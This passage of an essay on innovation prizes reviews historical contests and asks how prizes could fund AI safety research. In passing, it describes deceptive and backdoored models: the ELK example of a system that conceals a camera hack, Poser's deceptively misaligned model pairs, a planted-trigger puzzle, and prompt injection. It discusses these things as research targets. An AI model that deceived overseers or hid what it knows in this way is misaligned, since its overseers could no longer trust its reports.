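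*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examines how the number of competitors affected results in 9,661 of TopCoder's ordinary contests, in which groups of different sizes worked on the same 645 problems. People tried less hard when they had more rivals, as the theory of small tournaments predicts. But larger groups produced better winning solutions to problems that combined several areas of knowledge, where the right approach was uncertain. This supports allowing many entrants in contests for exploratory safety research. The study does not compare kinds of reward, so it cannot separate the effect of money from that of prestige or publicity. It also does not show what the programmers would have done without TopCoder.

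A contest for computing students at the University of California, San Diego, described in *Increasing STEM undergraduate participation in innovative activities* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2019), comes closest to a direct test of whether prizes bring about additional work. Students competed for prizes of $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000 by designing an app to help people fall asleep. After two months of announcements, 103 had signed up. The researchers then offered $100 each to 1,000 randomly chosen students who had not signed up, and 87 joined. About 8% of these recruits eventually submitted something, compared with nearly 10% of the volunteers, a difference that could easily be chance. Among students with good grades, recruits did about as well as volunteers, but among those with poor grades, recruits did much worse.

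On these figures, $8,700 in payments brought in about seven extra submissions, at roughly $1,200 each. The real cost was higher because the organisers also paid the volunteers $100 each, so that the money would not make the two groups behave differently. The recruits also had an extra week to sign up, which may be why a few of them joined. Students received the $100 for joining, whatever they produced, so it was more like a very small grant than a prize. It brought in students who had not signed up during two months of publicity for $8,000 in prizes.

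The same two economists later tested how to divide prize money. In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021), 184 people in Mexico had a weekend to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories get medical equipment. The economists randomly assigned contestants to compete for either a single prize of $15,000 or ten prizes between $600 and $6,000. About a third submitted an entry in either case. The judges ranked the single-prize entries almost 25% higher for novelty, but no higher on their other criteria, and they had only 42 entries to compare. Every contestant competed for a prize, so the result is better evidence of the kind of work prizes attract than of whether that work would have happened without them.

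### When teams spend more than the purse

Prize organisers often measure success by leverage, the ratio of what the teams spend to what the sponsor pays. Their favourite example is the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person spacecraft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. The aerospace designer Burt Rutan and the financier Paul Allen won it in 2004. Brunt and colleagues report that the 26 teams together spent more than $100 million, over ten times the prize.

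Such figures are uncertain. Kudymowa and colleagues quote an estimate of 40 times the purse for the same prize. The figures for all the prizes they looked at range from 2 to 50 times, and their best guess for an average large prize is 2 to 10 times. They did not check the underlying numbers, and they suspect that researchers study successful contests more often than failed ones. One of their examples, a ratio of three for the agricultural society, seems to come from comparing the prize money with the price of one machine rather than the cost of developing it.

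The prize money is also only part of what a sponsor pays. James English, a scholar of cultural prizes, told McKinsey that an award of $50,000 a year might cost $500,000 or more to run once the sponsor has paid for publicity and judging. By 1878, the agricultural society was offering five to ten awards a year with an average cash prize of around £50, and its trials cost about £2,000 a year.

The 25 losing teams' spending was a benefit if it made success more likely or left behind trained engineers, useful designs and new companies, but a cost if it only duplicated other teams' work, as in the example of the eight teams, or kept engineers from more valuable work.

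Suppose a $1 million prize for detecting deception in AI models attracts ten teams, each of which spends $500,000 worth of researchers' time. The sponsor can announce five-to-one leverage. But if four-fifths of that time would have gone to other safety research, the prize has added only $1 million of safety work. If running the contest cost another $1 million, each dollar the sponsor spent bought 50 cents' worth of extra work. The work may still be worth having, particularly if the prize moved people to a more important problem, but the leverage figure doesn't show whether it is.

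High leverage can even be a bad sign, because the easiest way to get it is to offer a small prize for something that a rich industry is already building. If a sponsor offered $1 million for a better way to stop chatbots from giving dangerous answers, and several frontier developers entered, the sponsor could count everything they spent on the problem toward the prize's leverage, even though they would have spent nearly all of it anyway.

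The same caution applies to money that teams raise from investors during a contest. XPRIZE Carbon Removal, a $100 million competition funded by Elon Musk's foundation, ran from 2021 to 2025. Over the same period, Microsoft and other companies were buying growing quantities of carbon removal, and in 2022 the US Congress more than tripled the tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it. Investors therefore had good reasons to back carbon removal companies with or without a prize. Reaching the final may well have helped a team raise money, since it showed that expert judges took the team seriously. Measuring how much it helped would require comparing the finalists with similar companies that narrowly missed the final. Even if finalists did raise more, their investors may have passed over competitors to back them, in which case the field as a whole gained no extra investment.

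### Reviewers on the evidence

In 2012 Williams described the evidence as a very small base for policy conclusions and urged agencies to run small field experiments. Ten years later, Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on the amount of innovation, the one on Victorian farm machinery. They trust the direction of its result but doubt that it reveals much about modern prizes. The best modern evidence they found concerns a side effect, increased collaboration. Researchers who took part in a 2005 contest for self-driving vehicles, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had 31% more co-authors a year over the following decade than similar researchers who did not. Kudymowa and colleagues recommend prizes where the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not, or where there is no adequate market. They advise sponsors to invest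 in a prize's prestige before offering very large sums of cash.

Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, published in July 2026, describes the evidence on causal impact and additionality as "still emerging" and admits that robust studies are lacking. It also calls prizes "a proven tool to spur innovation", which is hard to reconcile with that description. Challenge Works has a commercial interest in presenting prizes favourably, since it has delivered more than 100 of them in the past decade and funders come to it for advice. Its admission that the evidence is weak is therefore more credible than its praise for prizes. *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* also states that, on historical data, prizes create new activity without reducing innovation in other areas. The agricultural study showed only that inventors did not noticeably move between types of farm machine.

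Historians who look beyond the famous successes tend to be less impressed by prizes. *Inventing Prizes* (Khan, 2015) surveys evidence from Britain, France and the United States and finds that prize systems had several disadvantages, some of which may be unavoidable when administrators rather than markets decide the reward. *Prestige and Profit* (Khan, 2017), which studies London's Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, describes how the society came to believe its prizes had done little for technology and turned to lobbying for better patent laws. A sponsor's opinion of its own prizes, whether favorable or not, is no substitute for a comparison group.

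A funder of AI safety could cheaply produce better evidence than most of what is described above. It could list forty open problems that its advisers consider equally suitable, randomly choose twenty for prizes, and compare the published work on the two halves after two years. This would resemble the agricultural society's rotation, but with prizes assigned at random instead of by the calendar. A team that left a problem without a prize to work on one with a prize would reduce the work on one half and increase it on the other, without adding any research. The funder would therefore also have to ask entrants what they had put aside.

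## What happens when a large prize goes unclaimed?

Sponsors had awarded nearly every prize on McKinsey's list, but that count doesn't show how long payment took or how hard the winner had to fight for it. AI Impacts, for instance, lists the British longitude prize as awarded to the clockmaker John Harrison, with the dates 1714 to 1735. Harrison had only just brought his first sea clock to London in 1735, and Parliament did not pay him the last of his money until 1773.

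Other sponsors have let large prizes expire, cancelled them, withheld them or gone bankrupt. The table sorts six cases by the main reason the sponsor did not pay as planned.

| Prize | Purse | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude rewards, 1714 | Up to £20,000 | Harrison got his money in parts, until 1773 | Ambiguous test |
| Orteig Prize, 1919 | $25,000 | Lapsed after five years, then renewed and won in 1927 | Too hard for the first deadline |
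| Archon Genomics XPRIZE, 2006 | $10m | Cancelled in 2013 | Field passed part of the target |
| Google Lunar XPRIZE, 2007 | $30m | Expired in 2018 | Too hard for the deadline |
| XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion, 2020 | $15m | Judges withheld the $10m grand prize in 2024 | Ambiguous test |
| Future Fund AI Worldview Prize, 2022 | Up to $1.5m for one essay | Ended before its deadline | Sponsor could not pay |

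### Harrison and the longitude rewards

Sailors needed to know the exact time at a distant reference point to find their longitude, or east–west position, but no clock in 1714 kept good time on a rolling ship. The Longitude Act offered up to £20,000 for a solution. That was more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman, according to AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025), an American Institute of Physics summary of recent research on the prize. To win the full sum, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. It also had to prove "practicable and useful at sea", and the Act let the commissioners judging it decide what that meant.

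For 23 years, the longitude prize commissioners rejected weak proposals one at a time, more than a hundred in all, according to Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022). They first met as a group in 1737 to discuss Harrison's clock, which had shown on a voyage home from Lisbon that the ship was 60 miles off course. They agreed to pay Harrison £500, half of it in advance, to build a better one, and made more payments over the next three decades. He spent 19 years on his third clock but struggled to make it as accurate as the prize required. His fourth, which looked like a large pocket watch, did much better.

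The watch, now known as H4, went to Jamaica in 1761 and seemed to pass, but the commissioners decided the test was insufficient. They sent it to Barbados in 1764. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, it was wrong by 38.4 seconds after seven weeks, which corresponds to 9.6 geographical miles. The Act allowed 30 miles. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, the commissioners, by then called the Board of Longitude, accepted that H4 had met the strictest limit in the Act. But they recommended paying Harrison only half the reward once he had explained how it worked, and the rest once other makers had produced similar timekeepers. A draft of these terms at Royal Museums Greenwich also required him to hand over his timekeepers "for the use of the Public". Harrison thought the Board had changed the rules. Parliament wrote the new conditions into law in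 1765, and he received the first half that October. The dispute over the other half lasted until Parliament granted him £8,750 in 1773.

*Law and Longitude*, which considers how a court might have ruled, finds the Board's reading of the Act reasonable and finds no improper bias against clocks, contrary to the popular story that the Board cheated Harrison. There are good reasons for the paper's view. A navy gains little from one watch that nobody else can make, and the public had paid for a method it could use. But Harrison learned of the requirement for copies only after H4 had passed its second trial. Even a sensible condition is a poor incentive if inventors cannot know about it when they decide what to build.

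It is also unclear how much the £20,000 prize achieved. Works in Progress argues that the Board did most of its good by making grants, because Harrison could not have finished without the instalments and had been building clocks for over a decade before he applied. But *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017) uses a new dataset of chronometer inventors to argue that the prize itself drew in key inventors, and that the progress payments then helped to finance their research.

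### Races against a deadline

Raymond Orteig, a New York hotelier, offered $25,000 in 1919 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris and gave competitors five years. Nobody made a serious attempt, because aircraft engines were not yet reliable enough to run for the whole flight. Orteig renewed the offer and deposited the money in securities at a bank. By 1926 engines had improved and teams were competing seriously, and Lindbergh won the following May. The prize was the same amount as in 1919, so the extra time and better technology probably explain why the second offer succeeded. Six airmen died in other attempts or while preparing for them.

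The main prize in the Google Lunar XPRIZE went unclaimed. Google and the XPRIZE Foundation, a nonprofit that designs contests, announced the competition in 2007. Most of the money was for the first private team to land a spacecraft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures and video. The original deadline was the end of 2014, and after several extensions it became 31 March 2018. None of the five remaining teams could launch in time.

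The teams struggled with fundraising as well as engineering. Foust reports in *Eyes no longer on the prize* that the Israeli team SpaceIL had finished assembling its spacecraft but was still trying to raise $7.5 million. India's TeamIndus estimated that its technical work was 80 to 85% complete and its fundraising 50 to 60%. A team receives the prize money only after landing, so it must fund the launch with money from investors or donors who believe it will win. SpaceIL asked for another three to six months, and other teams also asked for more time, but Google let the prize expire.

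A few more months would probably not have produced a winner. SpaceIL's lander crashed on the Moon in 2019, and landers from ispace, the company behind the Japanese team, crashed in 2023 and 2025. In 2024, Intuitive Machines became the first company to make a soft landing. It had not competed for the prize and flew under a NASA contract.

### When the market got there first

Only eight organisations registered for the Archon genome-sequencing prize in its first few years. Davies (2011) reports in *Archon Genomics X Prize Revamps Rules Prior to 2013 Kick Off* that some observers blamed the strict rules. Meanwhile, the price of sequencing fell below the target of $10,000 per genome without the contest's help. In 2011 XPRIZE gave teams 30 days instead of ten, but cut the permitted cost to $1,000 per genome and allowed no more than one error per million base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. If nobody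 met every criterion, the best teams in three categories, including accuracy, would share the prize money.

XPRIZE cancelled the contest in August 2013, weeks before it was due to start, with two teams registered. Its founder, Peter Diamandis, wrote in HuffPost that sequencing was getting cheaper and faster regardless of the competition, and that companies could sequence a genome for less than $5,000 and were "moving quickly towards" the prize's goals. XPRIZE now goes further, saying that the industry had already exceeded the benchmarks by 2013. That was true of the original $10,000 cost limit, but the 2011 rules had lowered the limit to $1,000, a fifth of the figure Diamandis cited.

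Accuracy was further behind. The geneticist Craig Venter, who co-chaired the competition, said in Scientific American's *Craig Venter Sets X PRIZE for Human Genome Sequencing* that no production machine he had seen could win under the new rules, and that two companies' machines would give different results for the same genome. He thought companies had concentrated on price partly because there was little demand for greater accuracy. Diamandis did not name anyone who had since met the accuracy standard.

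Cancelling the prize saved the donors from paying for price cuts that were coming anyway. But the market had solved the profitable part of the problem, and a prize was most likely to prompt additional work on accuracy, so a narrower contest on accuracy might have been worth keeping.

### Passing every test and getting nothing

XPRIZE's Feed the Next Billion offered $7 million, $2 million and $1 million to the top three teams making a substitute for chicken breast or fish fillet. Midway through, XPRIZE gave the main sponsor, ASPIRE, an Abu Dhabi government body, a 90-day right of first refusal over contestants' future investments and licensing deals. AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand* reports that several companies, including Eat Just and Wild Type, then withdrew. Contestants said no company seeking venture capital could realistically accept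 the clause.

Six teams reached the final in July 2024, but the judges declared no winner. According to The National (2024), the judges included food scientists, chefs, environmental scientists and business experts. XPRIZE (2024) said the teams had come close and that it had paid out $3 million at the semi-final stage.

The finalists and XPRIZE disagree about the rules. Four finalists said in a joint statement that the grand prize should go to the three highest scorers as long as they met the pass/fail criteria, which they had. One of the judges, the food scientist Kantha Shelke, told AgFunderNews that no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant replied that the published guidelines contained no minimum score. Both could be right if the minimum appeared only in the judges' instructions. XPRIZE pointed to a clause that gave judges "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to declare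 a winner, so it may well have been within its rights. An industry source suspected that the sponsor had found none of the products worth investing in, but called this speculation.

### A sponsor that ran out of money

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, announced the AI Worldview Prize in September 2022. The prize offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for essays that changed the fund's mind about when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Entries were due by 23 December. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and the contest ended with no prize money or judges.

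Another funder, Open Philanthropy, ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes, so some of the writers' work may still have been used. Even if FTX had survived, entrants would have had little protection, because the largest awards depended on how far an essay moved the fund's own probability estimates, and no court could have checked that.

### Who bears the cost

Diamandis and his co-author argued in XPRIZE's statement on the lunar contest that a foundation whose prizes always have winners is not being ambitious enough. This has some merit, because the sponsor keeps most of the purse when nobody succeeds, and the teams may carry on. XPRIZE reported that the lunar teams and their parent companies had raised more than $300 million, ten times the purse. It also counted new space companies in four countries.

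The $300 million overstates what the prize achieved. It includes $90 million that ispace raised shortly before the deadline and, according to Foust, planned to spend on its own later missions. The chairman of Moon Express, another finalist, said that he started the company because it was a good business and that the prize would have been "icing on the cake". SpaceIL is better evidence of a lasting effect, since three engineers founded it to enter the contest and it launched a spacecraft after the prize money was no longer available.

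The food contestants came away with less. One told AgFunderNews that many teams had diverted resources from products they could sell to products that met the contest's criteria. Matching the protein content of meat, for example, could make the food less pleasant to eat. An equal split of the $3 million among the 28 semi-finalists would have given each about $107,000, and the contestant said the teams' costs far exceeded what XPRIZE provided. XPRIZE's sponsor had waited almost four years without getting the product it wanted.

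A sponsor that doesn't pay also makes the next prize more expensive. In the earlier example, a team with a 20% chance of success (p) needed a purse of at least $5 million to justify a $1 million attempt (c), assuming it would certainly be paid if it succeeded. If teams think the chance of being paid after a success is q, the smallest purse that attracts anyone is c/(pq). Suppose they see a 10% risk each year that the sponsor will cancel, go bankrupt or rewrite the rules, and the work takes five years. Then q is about 0.59, and the purse has to be about $8.5 million. Even a sponsor that would pay must offer about $3.5 million more for the same attempt if teams doubt it this much. Some of this cost falls on other sponsors. Another food contestant said they would encourage teams they knew to stay out of the competition.

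### The risks for an AI safety prize

The greatest danger for a safety prize that runs for three or four years is probably that the field will move on. Suppose a funder offers $20 million in 2026 for a way to detect deception in a particular open-weight model, with a deadline in 2029. That model is already months behind the strongest ones and will be obsolete long before the deadline. A team could still pass the test. Unlike the Archon donors, who got their money back, the funder would then have to pay for a method that might not work on any model in use.

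Frontier developers might also solve the problem first for commercial reasons, as sequencing companies did when they lowered prices. Funders can best guard against this by choosing a target that customers don't pay for, as Venter said was the case with sequencing accuracy.

Ambiguous criteria are almost as serious a problem. A sponsor who expects the field to change will want to keep the target vague or give the judges wide discretion, which can make the ambiguity worse. Judges of safety work also have good reason to ask for more evidence after an entry has passed, since a detector may have exploited a quirk of the test, much as H4 might have been accurate by luck. Some AI safety contests have already withheld their top awards.

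A goal that proves too hard for its deadline is less worrying, because the sponsor can renew the offer, as Orteig did. Renewing it helps little, though, if the safeguard has to be ready before a particular generation of models. Bankruptcy is the least likely of the four causes, but new donors with AI fortunes may hold much of their wealth in the shares of a few companies. If those shares fell sharply, several prizes could lose their funding at once.

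### Escrow, interim awards and rules for change

With escrow, an independent third party holds the prize money and releases it when the judges certify a winner. This protects entrants if the sponsor goes bankrupt or changes its mind, though perhaps not if the money was never rightfully the sponsor's. After FTX collapsed, the charity Effective Ventures agreed to return about $27 million that it had already received. Escrow can also be expensive for the donors Delaney has in mind, whose investments are growing fast. A donor who could double $10 million in five years gives up about $8 million by leaving it in an account that pays 4%. A bank guarantee might cost less.

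Escrow doesn't protect entrants from judges who refuse to name a winner, and it works only if entrants have an enforceable claim to the money. XPRIZE could return the Archon purse because it had not yet signed agreements with the teams. A sponsor who wants teams to start work early should sign such agreements when the teams register.

A sponsor can bear some of the risk of failure by paying interim awards or by paying part of the purse for a near miss. Interim awards reduce entrants' losses and can fund the next stage of the work, as the commissioners' advances did for Harrison. The lunar contest paid more than $6 million for milestones, but that was only about 2% of what the teams raised and far too little to pay for their missions. When no team met every requirement of the Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE, a contest for a portable diagnostic device, XPRIZE gave reduced prizes to the strongest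 teams in 2017.

The rules should also state from the start how the target can change. The deception prize could require each entry to work on open-weight models released in the six months before judging, rather than on a named model, and to beat the best published method by a set margin. The target would then move with the field without renegotiation. For changes that a formula can't cover, a panel independent of the sponsor could review the rules once a year, and teams already registered could choose to be judged under the old rules for a fixed period. If developers solved the problem on their own, the prize money could go to the next problem on a published list.

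The sponsor could settle in advance what counts as proof by paying half the prize when an entry passes a hidden test and the other half when a separate team reproduces the result from the published description alone. The Board of Longitude imposed similar terms on Harrison, but only after his watch had passed its test.

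## Do prizes steer safety research toward incremental and demonstrable results?

A sponsor who fixes the test in advance protects entrants from rule changes but also lets them ignore anything the test doesn't measure. If a prize pays for a detector's score on hidden models, a team gains nothing by finding out why the detector works, although the reason may determine whether it still works on next year's models. Economists have a well-developed theory of this problem, and there have now been enough AI safety contests to compare the theory with the entries that won.

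### The part that nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates the problem with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever is on the test.

In the model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure some results well, some badly and some not at all. A bonus for one task pulls attention away from the others. The case for the bonus weakens as the other tasks get harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a flat salary, even if the employer can measure one task well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus for it.

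Suppose a researcher has 100 days to divide between raising a detector's score (t₁ days) and learning why it works (t₂ days), and the result is worth √(t₁t₂). On a flat salary, a researcher who cares about the outcome spends 50 days on each, for a result worth 50. A prize for the score alone might lead the same person to spend 90 days on the score and 10 on understanding, which lowers the value to 30 even though the researcher works just as hard. Spending all 100 days on the score would lower it to zero. The salary produces the better result here only because this researcher would do the work without a bonus, which is a fair assumption about many people in AI safety but a poor one about a contractor with other clients.

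Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy, in which an employer gives the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another whose pay is closer to a salary. A safety funder could similarly offer prizes for detectors and pay salaries for theory. But researchers choose their own topics, so the prizes may draw theorists away from theory. In a quick 2022 investigation of a very large alignment prize, Rethink Priorities listed this loss of theorists' time as a possible drawback if the prize question was closer to engineering.

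### Time to fail

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asks how to pay someone to try a new method when a familiar one works tolerably well. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one is equally likely to be good, succeeding 80% of the time, or useless, never succeeding. The first attempt with the new method therefore has only a 40% chance of success. But a success shows that the method is good, and after a failure the researcher can go back to the familiar one. Over two attempts, starting with the new method yields 1.02 successes on average (0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5), compared with 1.00 for the familiar method. Over five attempts, the averages are 2.88 and 2.50. Anyone whose pay depends only on the first attempt will still choose the familiar method.

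In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Someone who fails first and succeeds later earns more than someone who succeeds first and fails later, because early success suggests that the person chose a safe approach. Researchers also need quick feedback, job security and a long-term contract that the employer can't withdraw.

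In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas in experiments with 379 people at a Harvard laboratory. Each player ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe and a spot in the business district. The most profitable spot was outside the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so players who moved there could expect to earn less until they found it. The experimenters randomly assigned players to different pay schemes.

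| Pay scheme | Players at the best location in the last round |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds only | 80% |
| Same, but the game ends after 10 rounds if profits are low | 45% |
| Same, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |

Ordinary pay for performance did worst, because players kept adjusting the old manager's recipe. The fixed wage left players free to explore but gave them little reason to explore carefully. Only 55% of fixed-wage players kept proper notes of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds.

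These results do not clearly favor grants over prizes, because the most successful scheme paid nothing for the first ten rounds beyond the $10 that everybody got for turning up, much as a prize with a distant deadline would. However, the players lost no money when they failed early, whereas a team competing for a prize has to pay its staff while its ideas fail. A small group that needs a promising result within six months to raise more money is closer to the players who faced an early end to the game. The experiment is also weak evidence about research that takes years, because a session lasted about an hour and the manager's letter gave players a hint that other locations might need a different strategy.

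### One strong rival

Unlike players in the lemonade experiment, prize contestants compete with one another. Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied 122 online logo design contests, which on average offered $250 and attracted 33 designers. Clients rated designs from one to five stars during each contest, and software measured how closely each new design resembled the designer's earlier ones.

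Designers who received five stars and had no strong rival usually submitted a near copy next. Having a five-star rival reversed at least half of this effect. Designers were most original when they had one competitor of similar quality, and so a roughly even chance of winning. When they had many strong competitors, they tended to give up. Original work was also risky, because a panel of professional designers rated it higher on average but disagreed about it more.

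A safety contest with a public leaderboard gives entrants information similar to what designers had in Gross's logo contests. The leader has a reason to refine their entry, a close second to try something new, and most of the others to drop out. Logos take far less time than research, and designing a new shape is different from having a new scientific idea. Still, Gross's findings count against the simple view that competing for money stifles originality. So does the Mexican software contest described earlier, in which a single large prize drew more novel entries than ten smaller ones.

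### What AI safety contests have paid for

Five contests between 2022 and 2025 asked for quite different things, from mathematical training strategies to sceptical essays.

| Contest | Purse | Entries | Awards | What won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022 | $5,000 to $50,000 per proposal | 197 | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, $274,000 in all | Proposals |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $250,000 | 99 | 11 third prizes, $55,000 in all | Demonstrations |
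| AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | $100,000 advertised | 118 | 7 prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and 5 mentions of $1,000 | Proposals and some theory |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $225,000 | 135 | 6 prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 | Critiques |
| SafeBench, 2025 | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | 8 prizes of $20,000 or $50,000 | Benchmarks |

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran the most theoretical of these prizes, on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a person would believe. In the Center's example, an AI system watches a diamond through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera to hide the theft, a person watching the feed will think the diamond is still there. A system that has learned to give the answers people expect may say so too, even though it has worked out that the diamond is gone.

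No experiment could settle whether a proposed solution would work in every case, so the Alignment Research Center relied on counterexamples. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the situations that had defeated every known training method. A proposal would earn $5,000 if it survived the whole list, so that the judges had to invent a new situation to break it. A sufficiently promising idea that the Center had not considered could earn $50,000. This made theory partly checkable, because the judges could test a proposal against known objections without having to decide whether it was right.

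Nobody won more than $20,000 in the Alignment Research Center's contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *ELK prize results* reports that most entries explored approaches the center's researchers had already considered, and that the proposals converged more than the researchers had expected. Fewer than twenty families of ideas covered about 90% of the entries. One winning idea was to penalise a model whose answers change sharply when the world has changed only a little. The judges' counterexample was a model that stores its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning.

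Some entries contained tricks and counterexamples that were new to the judges, and one purpose of the contest was to teach newcomers the problem. But the Alignment Research Center's own later work seems to have mattered more to its research. The Center described a problem from one of its papers, how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent, as central to its approach to ELK.

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize sought tasks on which language models do worse as they get bigger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes one winner, Memo Trap, in which a model must finish a famous quotation with the wrong word. Told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", larger models were more likely to write "fonder". The organisers had also planned a grand prize of $100,000 and five second prizes of $20,000. They awarded none of these because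 no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world, and they paid out 22% of the total prize money.

Researchers used the results quickly. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times more computing power than any model in the contest. According to McKenzie and colleagues, performance on seven of the eleven tasks began to improve again at that size, though on three of the seven it stayed below that of the smallest PaLM models. The failures were therefore less lasting than the contest's name suggested, but the discovery that such trends can reverse was useful. On one winning task, models improved and then got worse. It tested prompt injection, in which text that a model is supposed to process contains instructions that it wrongly obeys. Researchers were still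 studying prompt injection three years later, when a benchmark for it won a first prize at SafeBench.

The AI Alignment Awards asked how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in new circumstances but pursues the wrong goal. They also asked how to build advanced systems that let people shut them down. Open Philanthropy recommended a $75,000 grant for the shutdown contest. In *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the organisers called the questions very open-ended and said they were unsure how useful the contest would be. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* describes a clearly theoretical winning entry by Thane Ruthenis, who received $11,000 for arguing that a system in training latches onto something upstream of its intended goal that happens to correlate with it. Ruthenis had also won an ELK prize, so the two contests drew at least partly on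 the same people.

Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, which resembled the Future Fund's essay prize, mostly rewarded critiques of the case for alarm. One winning essay argued that financial markets did not expect advanced AI within 30 years. Another argued that models were less than 1% likely to become deceptively aligned by default, meaning that they would behave well in training while hiding other goals. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) asked researchers not to treat the winners as a guide to what Open Philanthropy thought most promising.

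The largest award in Schukraft's announcement, $75,000, went to the Forecasting Research Institute for work done outside the contest. The institute had run a tournament on existential risks in 2022, before the contest opened and without Open Philanthropy's money. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. A recognition prize could reward a project that took months and many participants, while the essay contest attracted arguments that one to three people could write.

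SafeBench asked only for benchmarks. According to the Center for AI Safety newsletter that announced the winners, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the judges considered how clearly an entry assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily people could evaluate the measurements. The last criterion explicitly favours work that is easy to measure.

SafeBench has the clearest record of use. Before the winners were announced, the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all tested models on one of them, Cybench, a set of forty professional-level hacking exercises. The award may therefore have recognised Cybench's success more than it caused it. Another winner, Poser, consists of 324 pairs of models, one well behaved and one deceptively misaligned, for testing whether researchers can use the models' internal workings to tell them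 apart. Delaney, Guest and Williams expected companies to neglect research on such deceptive models, so a benchmark contest can also reward neglected work.

Contestants in the $50,000 puzzle from Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel had to find a planted trigger, so success was about as easy to demonstrate as it gets in safety research. But they knew there was something to find, which an auditor of a real model does not, and a trick that exposes one planted trigger may not expose others. A solution therefore becomes a useful method only if it also works on triggers designed to evade it.

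### Counting the winners

The contests awarded 64 prizes, not counting honourable mentions and the puzzle. Half went to ELK proposals, 19 to benchmarks and demonstrations, seven to entries in the Alignment Awards and six to critiques. Benchmarks and demonstrations received $305,000, about a third of the money.

These figures don't show a general drift toward demonstrable work, because the contests mostly received the kind of work their organizers asked for. Most of the influence on research direction came from the organizers' choice of question. SafeBench, for example, could not have rewarded a theory, however good it was.

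There is more evidence of a pull toward small results. ELK entrants had less than two months and Inverse Scaling entrants had four, which is too short to develop a theory of alignment unless most of it already exists. Both contests offered much larger awards for bigger advances, and no one won them. But sponsors choose the deadline, and a prize could run for ten years. The bigger advances may also have been too hard, and grants over the same months might have produced nothing better.

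The sample can't show whether prizes have this effect, because it covers only a few well-known contests, with no comparison group and no record of what entrants would otherwise have done. Many losing entries were never published, so outsiders can't tell whether judges passed over more original ones. The categories also overlap, since a set of questions that large models get wrong is both a demonstration and a benchmark. Later use is easier to see for benchmarks than for theory, because companies often report their benchmark scores, while a theorist who changes direction after reading an essay may never mention it.

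### Open methods and judged ideas

A prize that fixes the goal and leaves the method open can attract people whom a grant committee would not have chosen. ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, runs a contest in which programs try to solve abstract reasoning puzzles accurately and at low cost. In 2025, nobody won the grand prize. ARC Prize paid $25,000 for the highest score, 24%, and $50,000 for the best paper, which described a way of reasoning with tiny networks when most of the industry was building enormous ones. The contest concerns capabilities, not safety, but a safety sponsor could also offer one award for the best score and a larger one for the best idea.

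Rethink Priorities also expected that a large alignment prize could bring in unconventional approaches, perhaps from mathematicians or psychologists working together. Its investigation took about 16 hours, and the author called it very preliminary. It also reports that participation in earlier contests run by the Center for AI Safety depended heavily on whether the topic belonged to mainstream research. The author therefore recommended waiting until a well-cited paper had formalised a problem before offering a very large prize for it. That is sensible advice for attracting entrants, but it means the prize comes after someone else has funded the most original step.

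Prizes with expert judges can reward theory without any score, as the ELK contest and the Alignment Awards did, but the judging is less predictable. The ELK judges admitted to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of their contest, and Schukraft could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different essays. Entrants have less reason to spend a year on an entry if it may lose for reasons unrelated to its quality.

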